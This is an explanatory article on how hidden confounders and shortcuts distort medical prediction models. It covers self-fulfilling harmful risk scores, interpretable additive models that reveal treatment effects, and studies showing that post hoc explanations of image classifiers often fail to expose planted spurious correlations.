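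The fall in accuracy has more than one possible explanation. If a mutation itself makes a tumour more abnormal, grade is a mediator between the mutation and the tissue's appearance. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove a real effect of the mutation along with any confounding. A stratified test shows that a model's accuracy depends on grade, but finding out why requires knowledge of the biology. The reason may matter little to a doctor choosing a drug, because a model that cannot distinguish two high-grade tumours with different mutations is a poor substitute for a molecular test. Dawood and colleagues think the models can still help decide which patients to test first.

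### When a harmful model stays accurate

All these tests use records of what happened before anyone acted on the model. Once doctors follow its predictions, they change the outcomes a later test measures. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who devised the radiotherapy example, worked out when a harmful model will still look accurate.

A simple case has one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Doctors treat the patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. This means treating those with the best prospects if the outcome is good, such as survival, and those at highest risk if it is bad, such as a heart attack. A model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under this policy than under the one it replaced. A model and its threshold are self-fulfilling if the model's AUC is at least as high after deployment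 as before.

Their main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Before deployment, doctors treated everyone or no one.
2. After deployment, they treat one of the two groups and not the other.
3. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

They also prove that the AUC cannot fall, and so the model is self-fulfilling, if doctors reserve the treatment for patients with the best predicted outcomes and the treatment does not reduce either group's chance of a good outcome. This holds whether the original AUC was high or low, provided that each group has some good and some bad outcomes. If everyone used to get the treatment, such a model is also harmful whenever the group that loses the treatment would have benefited from it.

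The radiotherapy example meets these conditions. Suppose a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 60% of the patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours are alive. A model trained on these records predicts better survival for slow tumours, so the centre stops treating the fast ones. Only the fast tumours had responded to radiotherapy, so survival in that group falls to 20%.

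| | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of all survivors who had slow tumours (sensitivity) | 60/100 = 60% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Share of all deaths that were from fast tumours (specificity) | 60/100 = 60% | 80/120 = 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients died, but the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 because the model already ranked patients with fast tumours lower, and withholding their treatment widened the survival gap between the groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

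Some harmful models lose accuracy instead. In the school example, the students whom the model ranked as safer would lose their mentors and then drop out more often than their classmates, so the model's AUC would fall below 0.5. Testing the model again would reveal the problem, but only after those students had dropped out.

A change in AUC therefore has no fixed meaning. Under the theorem's assumptions, its meaning depends on whom the doctors treat and what they did before:

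| Doctors now treat patients with | Policy before deployment | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best predicted outcomes | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| The best predicted outcomes | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| The worst predicted outcomes | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| The worst predicted outcomes | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

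The last row includes the most familiar use of a risk score, offering a new preventive drug to people at high risk. If the drug works, fewer of them fall ill, the two groups become more alike, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the score because its accuracy had declined would end a successful programme.

Developers also check calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer centre's model fails this check after deployment because it still gives patients with fast tumours a 40% chance and only 20% of them survive, a problem the AUC did not reveal.

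But a good model would have raised the same alarm. In the theorem's setting, the change in a group's outcome rate after deployment is:

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

The change in treatment is 1 if the group gains the treatment, −1 if it loses it and 0 if nothing changes. For fast tumours, radiotherapy raised survival by 20 percentage points and the group lost it, so survival changed by −1 × 20 = −20 points. A model that was calibrated on the old records predicts each group's old rate. If it is also calibrated after deployment, it predicts the new rate too, so the two rates must be equal and the product must be zero. In every group, either the treatment did not change or it had no effect. A model that stays calibrated has therefore changed nothing that matters to patients, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is useless for treatment decisions.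 (It could still be useful for other things, such as planning how many beds a ward will need.)

Developers often respond to lost calibration by retraining the model on recent data. At the cancer centre, this would make matters worse. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for fast tumours, with an AUC of 0.71, which would give the centre an even stronger reason to withhold treatment.

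The theorem covers a much simpler situation than most hospitals face, because real models use many features and real doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. The paper leaves such cases to later work and recommends the table only for judging models that hospitals have already deployed without proper evaluation. Still, some real policies resemble the example. In small cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

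*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records will not show it, because none of these patients will have received the improved treatment.

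Guidance from regulators mostly overlooks this problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed documents from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, and found that the monitoring described in them focuses on predictive performance. Tracking patients' outcomes would be more informative, but outcomes may also change for other reasons, such as staffing changes or a new drug. The most reliable check is a trial that gives the model to some doctors at random, as the pneumonia researchers proposed in 1997.

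### What stricter tests can expose

Matched and stratified tests can show that a model depends on a particular variable. A harsher test reverses the association between that variable and the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) evaluates models on the original test set, a balanced set in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, and an inverted set in which 95% of the images have a combination of shortcut and label that was rare in training. A model that ignores the shortcut should do about equally well on all three, while one that depends on it may do worse than chance on the inverted set.

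Researchers must identify the variable before they can build any of these tests. *MIMM-X* (2025) makes the same point about rebalancing training data, which can stop a model from learning a shortcut but requires knowing what the shortcut is. The variable must also be recorded, even if the model never uses it. Badgeley and colleagues could match on the scanner because Mount Sinai had stored that information with each image. The largest public collections of medical images at the time did not include it. The pneumonia researchers could not have run a matched test for intensive care because their data did not show who had received it.

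Even recording a variable does not help if the variable completely separates positive cases from negative ones. In the first covid-19 dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Neither source had both positive and negative images to compare, so no matched or stratified test for the source was possible.

An external test can reveal a problem even if nobody has identified the hidden variable in advance. If a hidden cause differs between the two hospitals, the score may drop, although the developers will still have to find out why. If the cause is the same in both places, as it could be in the asthma case, the score may not change.

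In the hip-fracture study, finding the problem depended on the choice of variables. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched only on age and sex, the obvious candidates, the AUC would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.76 and the model would have seemed sound. They found the problem because they also tried symptoms and hospital variables, many of which earlier studies had suggested. They left out hundreds of other fields in each image file, mostly because they considered them minor technical details or close duplicates of variables they already had. Some newer methods propose candidate variables automatically, but researchers still need a matched or stratified test to find out whether the model depends on them.

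## What can a transparent model show, and what does it leave hidden?

Matched and stratified tests need a suspected variable, and reading a transparent model is one way to find one.

### How an additive model works

Statisticians call a model that adds up one curve per feature a generalized additive model (GAM). Plain additive models can be less accurate than opaque ones because they cannot represent features that matter in combination. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for a small number of pairs:

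log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a baseline, f₁ is a curve that gives the score for each value of feature x₁, and f₁₂ is a heat map with a score for each combination of x₁ and x₂. The 2015 pneumonia model had this form, with 46 single-feature terms and 10 heat maps.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 10% risk has log-odds of −2.2. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to 23%. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues found a score of about −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 for those aged 86. For a patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk, these scores give risks of 7.8% and 14%, respectively.

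Developers centre each term by subtracting its average over the training patients. A score of zero then means the feature neither raises nor lowers the patient's risk compared with the average. For a yes-or-no feature, the relevant number is the gap between its two scores. The 20% reduction in the odds of death for asthma corresponds to a gap of 0.22.

The pneumonia model's curves came from a method now known as the explainable boosting machine. It builds them out of small decision trees, each of which splits patients at a few cut points and assigns a value to each group:

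1. The algorithm starts with the same prediction for every patient.
2. It fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve.
3. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times.
4. It freezes the curves and ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the errors that remain. With 46 features there are 1,035 pairs. It then fits heat maps for the best few.

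Developers repeat the fitting on random resamples of the patients, average the results and use their spread to draw error bars. Because the fitting cycles through the features one at a time, the model is less likely to attribute the whole effect of a weaker feature to a stronger one correlated with it. The curves are made of steps, so they can have sharp jumps, which smoother methods tend to blur.

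### Searching the curves for traces of treatment

Lengerich and colleagues used sudden changes in risk to look for unrecorded treatment. They assumed that untreated risk changes smoothly as a laboratory value rises, so a sudden change in the observed risk at a round number may mean that doctors are starting a treatment at that value.

Suppose a patient's risk of death is 5% times a laboratory value without treatment, and 12% with treatment, whatever the value. Doctors would do best to start treatment at a value of 2.4, where the two risks are equal, but their guideline sets the threshold at 4.

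| Laboratory value | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Observed risk if all doctors follow the guideline | Observed risk if half the patients at 4 and all those from 5 get treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 30% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

When doctors follow the guideline strictly, the observed risk climbs to nearly 20% just below 4 and then drops to 12%. When they follow it loosely, the drop becomes a hump. Lengerich and colleagues simulated several kinds of treatment benefit, found that the distortions fell into two classes, jumps and reversals of direction, and wrote a test for each.

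The jump test examines one cut point at a time. Let t₁, t₂, … be the cut points of a curve and y₁, y₂, … the heights at them. To test the jump at tⱼ, the researchers replace it with a straight line between the neighbouring cut points:

line(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁) × (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁)

They then compare how probable the recorded outcomes are under the two versions:

T = log P(outcomes | curve with the jump) − log P(outcomes | curve with the line)

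A positive T means the jump fits the outcomes better than a gradual change. The researchers refit the model on 100 resamples to get a confidence interval for T. The interval matters because an algorithm that chose its steps to fit the records will often find some that fit slightly better by luck.

The reversal test uses the slope of the curve around each cut point:

slope = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

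It discards slopes of zero and keeps only the signs of the others, which might run + + + + − − −. A change-point algorithm, which detects where a sequence starts to behave differently, then estimates the probability that the direction changes at each cut point.

Lengerich and colleagues search only for peaks. A valley usually marks the healthy range, since many measurements, such as body temperature, are dangerous when too low or too high. A peak in the middle means that patients with moderately abnormal values die more often than those with severely abnormal ones. Disease alone seldom produces that pattern, but doctors can produce it by treating only the severe cases aggressively. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In the pneumonia data, its curve has a valley near 1 mg/dL, which is normal, and a peak near 3.5 mg/dL. The latter value is a threshold in APACHE II, a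 standard severity score for intensive care.

### Sodium and creatinine in intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues compared such curves with treatment records in three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays.

In all three, the risk of death was low when blood sodium was in the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L and rose on either side. But it began to fall again at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in the newest version showed that doctors gave more water and electrolyte replacement once sodium reached about 150.

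The curve for creatinine shows the kidney pattern described earlier, with a peak that became more pronounced over time. In the newest version, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous blood filtering, which does the work of failing kidneys, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit if doctors used this treatment more widely.

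The treatment records make the explanation more convincing, because treatment increased at about the levels where risk fell, but they don't establish that the treatment caused the fall. Some patients with very high creatinine may have had kidney failure for years and been on regular dialysis. They could have entered intensive care less acutely ill than patients whose kidneys had just begun to fail. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies, which plan the research first and then follow patients over time, would be needed to establish a causal link.

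The agreement between the three versions is also weaker evidence than it looks. All the patients came from one hospital, and *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the second version includes the patients from the first, with some values recoded. The oldest version covers 2001 to 2008 and the newest 2008 to 2019, so comparing those two is more informative.

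### Comparing a model with experts

Gennatas and colleagues looked for hidden causes by measuring where doctors' judgments differed from the data. They used the oldest version of MIMIC, with 17 features for 24,508 patients, and trained a model made of 126 rules. Each rule defines a group of patients by a few features, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score.

Fifteen clinicians then rated on a five-point scale how much belonging to each group raised or lowered a patient's risk of death, without seeing the death rates. They took 41 minutes on average. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by actual death rate, then investigated the 12 rules whose two ranks differed most.

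One of these rules covered patients with the lowest scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how well a patient responds. Clinicians ranked these patients as being at far higher risk than the data indicated. The reason was intubation, in which doctors put a tube into the windpipe so a machine can help the patient breathe. Staff could not assess the responses of intubated patients, and the database recorded the lowest score for all of them. The 1,236 patients with low scores who were not intubated had a death rate of 28%, compared with 19% for the 6,493 intubated patients. Combining the two groups would give a death rate of about 20%, which would make a low score look much less dangerous than it is.

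Two more of the 12 rules involved a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Clinicians considered high values reassuring, but patients who had them died more often than expected. Among patients with values above about 337, 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, compared with 13% of those who were. Hospitals had mostly taken this measurement from sicker patients. It was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of them not intubated, and the researchers had filled each gap with the average value of 332.6. The model could therefore use the measurement as a proxy for intubation. A separate model trained to predict intubation from the other features was 97% accurate.

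Intubation was not one of the model's inputs, so the model had no curve for it. The researchers found it because it distorted two features that doctors understood well. They then had to use a later version of the database to reconstruct who had been intubated, and ask the database's maintainers about the coma scores.

Most of the 12 disagreements had other explanations. Gennatas and colleagues concluded that clinicians had overestimated the danger of being over 80 and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea, another waste product. These conclusions are also uncertain. If intensive-care units admit only the fitter patients over 80, this selection may make the data misleading, and the clinicians may be right about old age.

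### What the curves leave hidden

A model has no curve for a feature that is not in its data. The pneumonia team of the 1990s worried about pregnancy, but it was not one of their 46 features. A transparent model would have spread any effect of pregnancy over age, sex and other features, where it would have been hard to recognise.

Developers can also hide confounders by removing features before they inspect the model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used software to reduce 1,423 features to the 80 most useful before anyone inspected the model's curves. They warn that this step may have removed important confounders. In the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises training on every available feature first, including suspicious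 ones, and editing the model only after seeing what it has learned.

**Unsurprising distortions.** Someone also has to find the pattern odd. Readers are likely to accept a distorted effect that points in the expected direction, as in the diabetes example, and the automatic tests can miss it too. For example, if doctors treat the same share of patients at every level of a laboratory value, and the treatment reduces everyone's odds of death equally, the whole curve shifts up or down but gains no jump or peak. The tests also can't pick out a feature like asthma, because the curve of a feature with only two values always has one step and can never have a peak, so people had to notice the asthma pattern themselves.

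When two features are closely correlated, the model can divide an effect between them in many ways without losing accuracy. Suppose a hospital records asthma and inhaler use, and nearly every patient with asthma uses an inhaler while few others do. The model might then split an effect of −0.22 into −0.11 for each feature, which a reader could dismiss as noise.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that the choice of algorithm can determine which effects a model shows. They trained several additive models on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. Three of the models had AUCs between 0.743 and 0.745: a standard boosting machine, a version that always picks the most useful feature next, and a model made of smooth curves. The smooth model showed a strong effect of race, while the version that picks the most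 useful feature showed almost none, probably because it captured the effect through correlated features. Someone who saw only that version might have concluded that race played no part. Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects over more features for finding patterns like this, though they say there is no easy way to tell which version is closer to the true causes.

Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. This can explain a prediction, but it would not reveal a harmful pattern that affects other patients.

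In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting all 85 terms, or about three minutes each. At that rate, 4,000 terms would take nearly 190 hours. The team found problems with 33 terms and removed 18. Five of the removed terms concerned a blood-clotting test that the hospital had changed in 2019, which made the older patterns useless for new patients. All five heat maps were also among the 18. They were the model's five most important terms, but the doctors could not work out what they meant for patients.

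The team also had trouble deciding what counted as a problem. Most curves looked odd somewhere, and the researchers expect that another team would have made different choices. Members tended to invent explanations for curves even when they had no clear evidence, and they were more inclined to trust a curve that was hard to understand.

Jumps and peaks can also appear by chance where there are few patients. In the pneumonia model, risk seems to fall after age 100, but the error bars are wide enough that it may not change at all. Resampling helps detect this kind of error because the curve will differ from one sample to the next.

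Resampling is less useful when the method itself tends to produce jumps. Chang and colleagues attributed dips in the blood pressure risk curve near 175, 200 and 225 to doctors' treatment thresholds. But in another experiment they replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones that followed a smooth curve, and the boosted trees still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least two of the supposed treatment effects could therefore be artefacts. A jump at a round number is a reason to look for treatment records, as Lengerich and colleagues did for sodium and creatinine, but it is not a substitute for those records.

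### Do people notice errors in a transparent model?

Doctors can learn to read these curves. Hegselmann et al., in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked doctors to judge statements about risk curves as true or false, and 83% of the answers were correct. Complex curves were harder to interpret. But a doctor who understands a curve may still fail to notice that a prediction is wrong.

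In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people detect a model's errors, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Both groups saw the same predictions, but only one also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

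Seeing the model's formula helped people guess its predictions but did not help them spot a bad one. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which led the model to price it far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than those who could not. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States and had the same result.

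In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse when there was no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one.

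These experiments are good evidence against the idea that showing people a model's formula will by itself help them catch its mistakes. They are less informative about searching a model for hidden causes, because the participants were not experts and judged one apartment at a time, while an auditor reads the whole model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom test by checking how much weight the formula put on bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with an opaque model.

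*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that came closer to an audit. The researchers gave 42 people the curves of an additive model that predicted bicycle rentals. They had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants knew that the model was imperfect and practised on examples with the correct answers. Their own predictions were then off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But when asked which part of a curve was wrong, they chose correctly only about a third of the time, compared with one sixth expected from guessing. Many participants may have used common sense about cycling to correct the predictions without knowing where the model had gone wrong.

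Kruschel and colleagues had no group with an opaque model, so their study can't show whether the curves helped. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared transparent and opaque models, also for bicycle demand. People who saw a transparent model made slightly smaller errors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Seeing the whole model may not improve understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who saw a model's complete structure had a worse understanding of what they were shown than people who saw a list of important features, but they were also less likely to read things into it that weren't there.

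### Should high-stakes models have to be transparent?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build transparent models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She thinks relying on explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says most developers never try to build a transparent model, and expresses doubt that an opaque one is ever necessary when the stakes are high. Caruana bases his version of the argument on hidden causes. He says he and his colleagues find problems like the asthma pattern every time they apply transparent models to a new dataset.

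On tabular data, transparent models often perform about as well as opaque ones. Across ten datasets, Chang and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.866 for both the boosting machine and opaque boosted trees. Hegselmann and colleagues' final model, with 67 curves, did about as well as an opaque model with all 1,423 features. The usual objection, which Weld and Bansal (2018) raise in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, is that transparent models may perform worse than more complex ones such as deep neural networks. Transparent models do sometimes perform worse. On one of Chang and colleagues' datasets, which came from intensive care, an opaque random forest had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.834 for the boosting machine. A hospital would have to decide whether being able to inspect the model was worth the lower AUC.

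Weld and Bansal also doubt that transparency is enough, because people cannot question a model whose features they don't understand, and a model with too many terms can overwhelm them. Where only an opaque model performs well enough, Weld and Bansal would explain it with a simpler model and let people ask follow-up questions. They acknowledge that such an explanation may hide something important.

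The evidence supports Rudin and Caruana for tables with up to about a hundred meaningful features. On such data, a transparent model usually loses little accuracy, and people inspecting one have repeatedly found problems that would have raised its score on a held-out test. But a rule requiring transparent models would achieve little unless it also required that someone with the right knowledge inspect them and have enough time to do so.

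Images are a harder case. Rudin believes that transparent models could also replace opaque ones in some computer vision tasks, but a sum of one-feature curves is not a promising way to build them. Even a small X-ray, at 299 × 299, has 89,401 pixels, and a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel.

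## Do explanations of image classifiers reveal an unknown shortcut?

Most image classifiers are opaque neural networks, so developers use post hoc explanations to find out what a network has learned. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known success from 2019. Researchers made heat maps for a classifier that distinguished horses from cars in pictures, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. But it is easier to confirm a suspected shortcut than to notice one that nobody has thought of.

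### Three kinds of explanation

**Feature attribution** gives each pixel a score for its importance to a prediction, and developers usually display the scores as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided backpropagation traces the class score back through the network and discards negative signals on the way. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline, often an all-black picture:

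importance of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient between the baseline and the image

**Concept activation** measures how much a class depends on something the auditor names, such as a hospital tag. The best-known method, TCAV, works as follows:

1. The auditor collects some images with a tag and some without.
2. The network processes them, and the auditor records the activations, which are the numbers that one of its inner layers produces.
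3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights define a direction that stands for "tag".
4. The auditor measures how much the score for a class rises when the activations move slightly in that direction.

The direction may not represent the concept the auditor intended. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that the classifiers in step 3 often reach high accuracy by relying on features that are only correlated with the concept.

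**Training-example ranking** looks for the training images that most affected a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the error on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more, without retraining the network:

influence = −∇ℓ(test image)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training image)

Here ℓ is the model's error on an image, ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases that error fastest, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. If a test image has a hospital tag and nearly all its top-ranked training images have one too, the network may be relying on the tag.

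### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested all three kinds of explanation on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The networks estimated children's age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified ten breeds of dog. The researchers altered the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes, or by blurring the background.

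To check that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked it and that the network had put in other classes. They then added the shortcut and counted how many images moved to the altered class. The network's spurious score is the fraction that moved, so if adding a tag moves 90 of 100 images to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a network as reliant on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

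They then scored how visually similar the heat maps were. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The score ranges below cover four attribution methods on the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A reliant network's map of an image with the shortcut, and an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
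| Cause for concern | A reliant and a normal network's maps of an image without the shortcut | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | A reliant and a normal network's maps of an image with the shortcut | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score is good on the known-signal measure and bad on the other two. The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image but largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

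The maps also highlighted tags that a network was not using. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps from normal networks resembled the ideal tag-only map slightly more (0.76) than those from networks that relied on the tags (0.71). Someone who saw these maps could easily have rejected a normal network.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no sign of an unknown tag, but three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two networks' maps looked different. This may be only because the networks were trained separately. In any case, a different-looking map warns readers only if they can see what is wrong with it.

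TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only for the joints and bones that radiologists use to judge age, the scores did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a shortcut and normal networks. But TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

Training-example ranking could even make a network that relies on the shortcut look better. Developers sometimes check whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. Networks that relied on the shortcut did well on this check, probably because every tagged training image was in the same class.

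### Could people spot the flawed model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
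|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the reliant model. Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV still lowered that model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who got that answer would still not know that anything was wrong. People who saw training examples gave the normal and reliant models the same median rating.

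The participants were not radiologists, and the task involved dog breeds, not medicine. Experts might notice more, but they might also misinterpret what they notice. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that when a map correctly highlights a shortcut, a user may conclude that the map is bad because it isn't what they expected.

### Why images without the shortcut reveal so little

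The failure is partly structural. Suppose a network calculates its score for "pre-puberty" like this:

score = g(bones) + h(tag)

The term h(tag) is 5 when the image has a tag and 0 when it does not, and small changes to an untagged image leave it at 0. For an untagged image, the score and its gradients therefore come from g(bones) alone. A sound network that used only g(bones) would produce the same gradient map, so even an expert could not tell from the map which network produced it.

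The auditor can see the problem only by inspecting an image with a tag. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must explain the score for the class that the tag signals. Training-example ranking has the same requirement, and with TCAV the auditor has to think of testing for tags.

An auditor who looks through enough held-out images may still come across a highlighted tag by chance, because those images usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data. A hospital that checks a purchased model only on its own images is more likely to miss the shortcut, since its images may have no tags.

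Starting from the network's mistakes could also help. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines training-example ranking with heat maps to show which part of a training image influenced a prediction. In one test, the researchers planted a patch in the training data that led networks to mistake ships for dogs, then traced those errors back to the training images. They chose the test images because they knew about the patch, but an auditor could begin with any ship the network had misclassified as a dog.

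### Can a computer see a difference that people miss?

Real networks are rarely as simple as the equation above. A network that can rely on a tag may learn less about bones, which could affect its explanations even for untagged images. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether explanations show such effects.

For each of three planted shortcuts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to decide, from a single explanation, whether the network relied on the shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

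The networks classified simple computer-generated shapes. On flat shapes, heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83, training examples 0.80 to 0.89 and a concept method 0.71 to 0.74. On three-dimensional shapes, heat maps scored at least 0.98, training examples 0.68 to 0.87 and the concept method 0.57 to 0.72. The heat maps for three-dimensional shapes were almost as revealing when the image had no shortcut and came from an unrelated class, although Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in them that would alert a person.

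They also found that the cause-for-concern measure could not distinguish a useless explanation from a nearly perfect one. Heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about any network, scored 0.996, while idealised maps that highlighted the stripe scored 0.991. The Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the idealised maps.

These results show that the explanations contain more information than people can see, at least for simple shapes. They are less useful to someone with only one network, who has no collection of flawed and sound networks to train a classifier on and would have to choose a shortcut to plant in order to make one. Cardozo and colleagues did not give the classifiers the shortcut's location, but they trained and tested each one on the same shortcut, so the scores don't show whether a classifier can detect a shortcut it wasn't trained on.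 A classifier trained to detect reliance on stripes might not detect reliance on a hospital tag.

An auditor could instead train one network that does not rely on the shortcut and use it for comparison, but rebalancing the training data to prevent that reliance requires knowing what the shortcut is.

### Heat maps highlight whatever stands out

Clark and colleagues investigated the false alarms further with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some on data with the watermark on half of each, and the rest on pictures without watermarks. Networks trained on the 80/20 data had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had relied on it. Networks trained on the 50/50 data scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

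All five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the importance of an average area, however the network had been trained. If heat maps reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have been much more prominent for the 80/20 networks. Whether the image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area, while the difference between 80/20 and 50/50 training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced similar maps.

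The brightness of the watermark also affected the explanations. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate. But two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than they gave the same area without a watermark.

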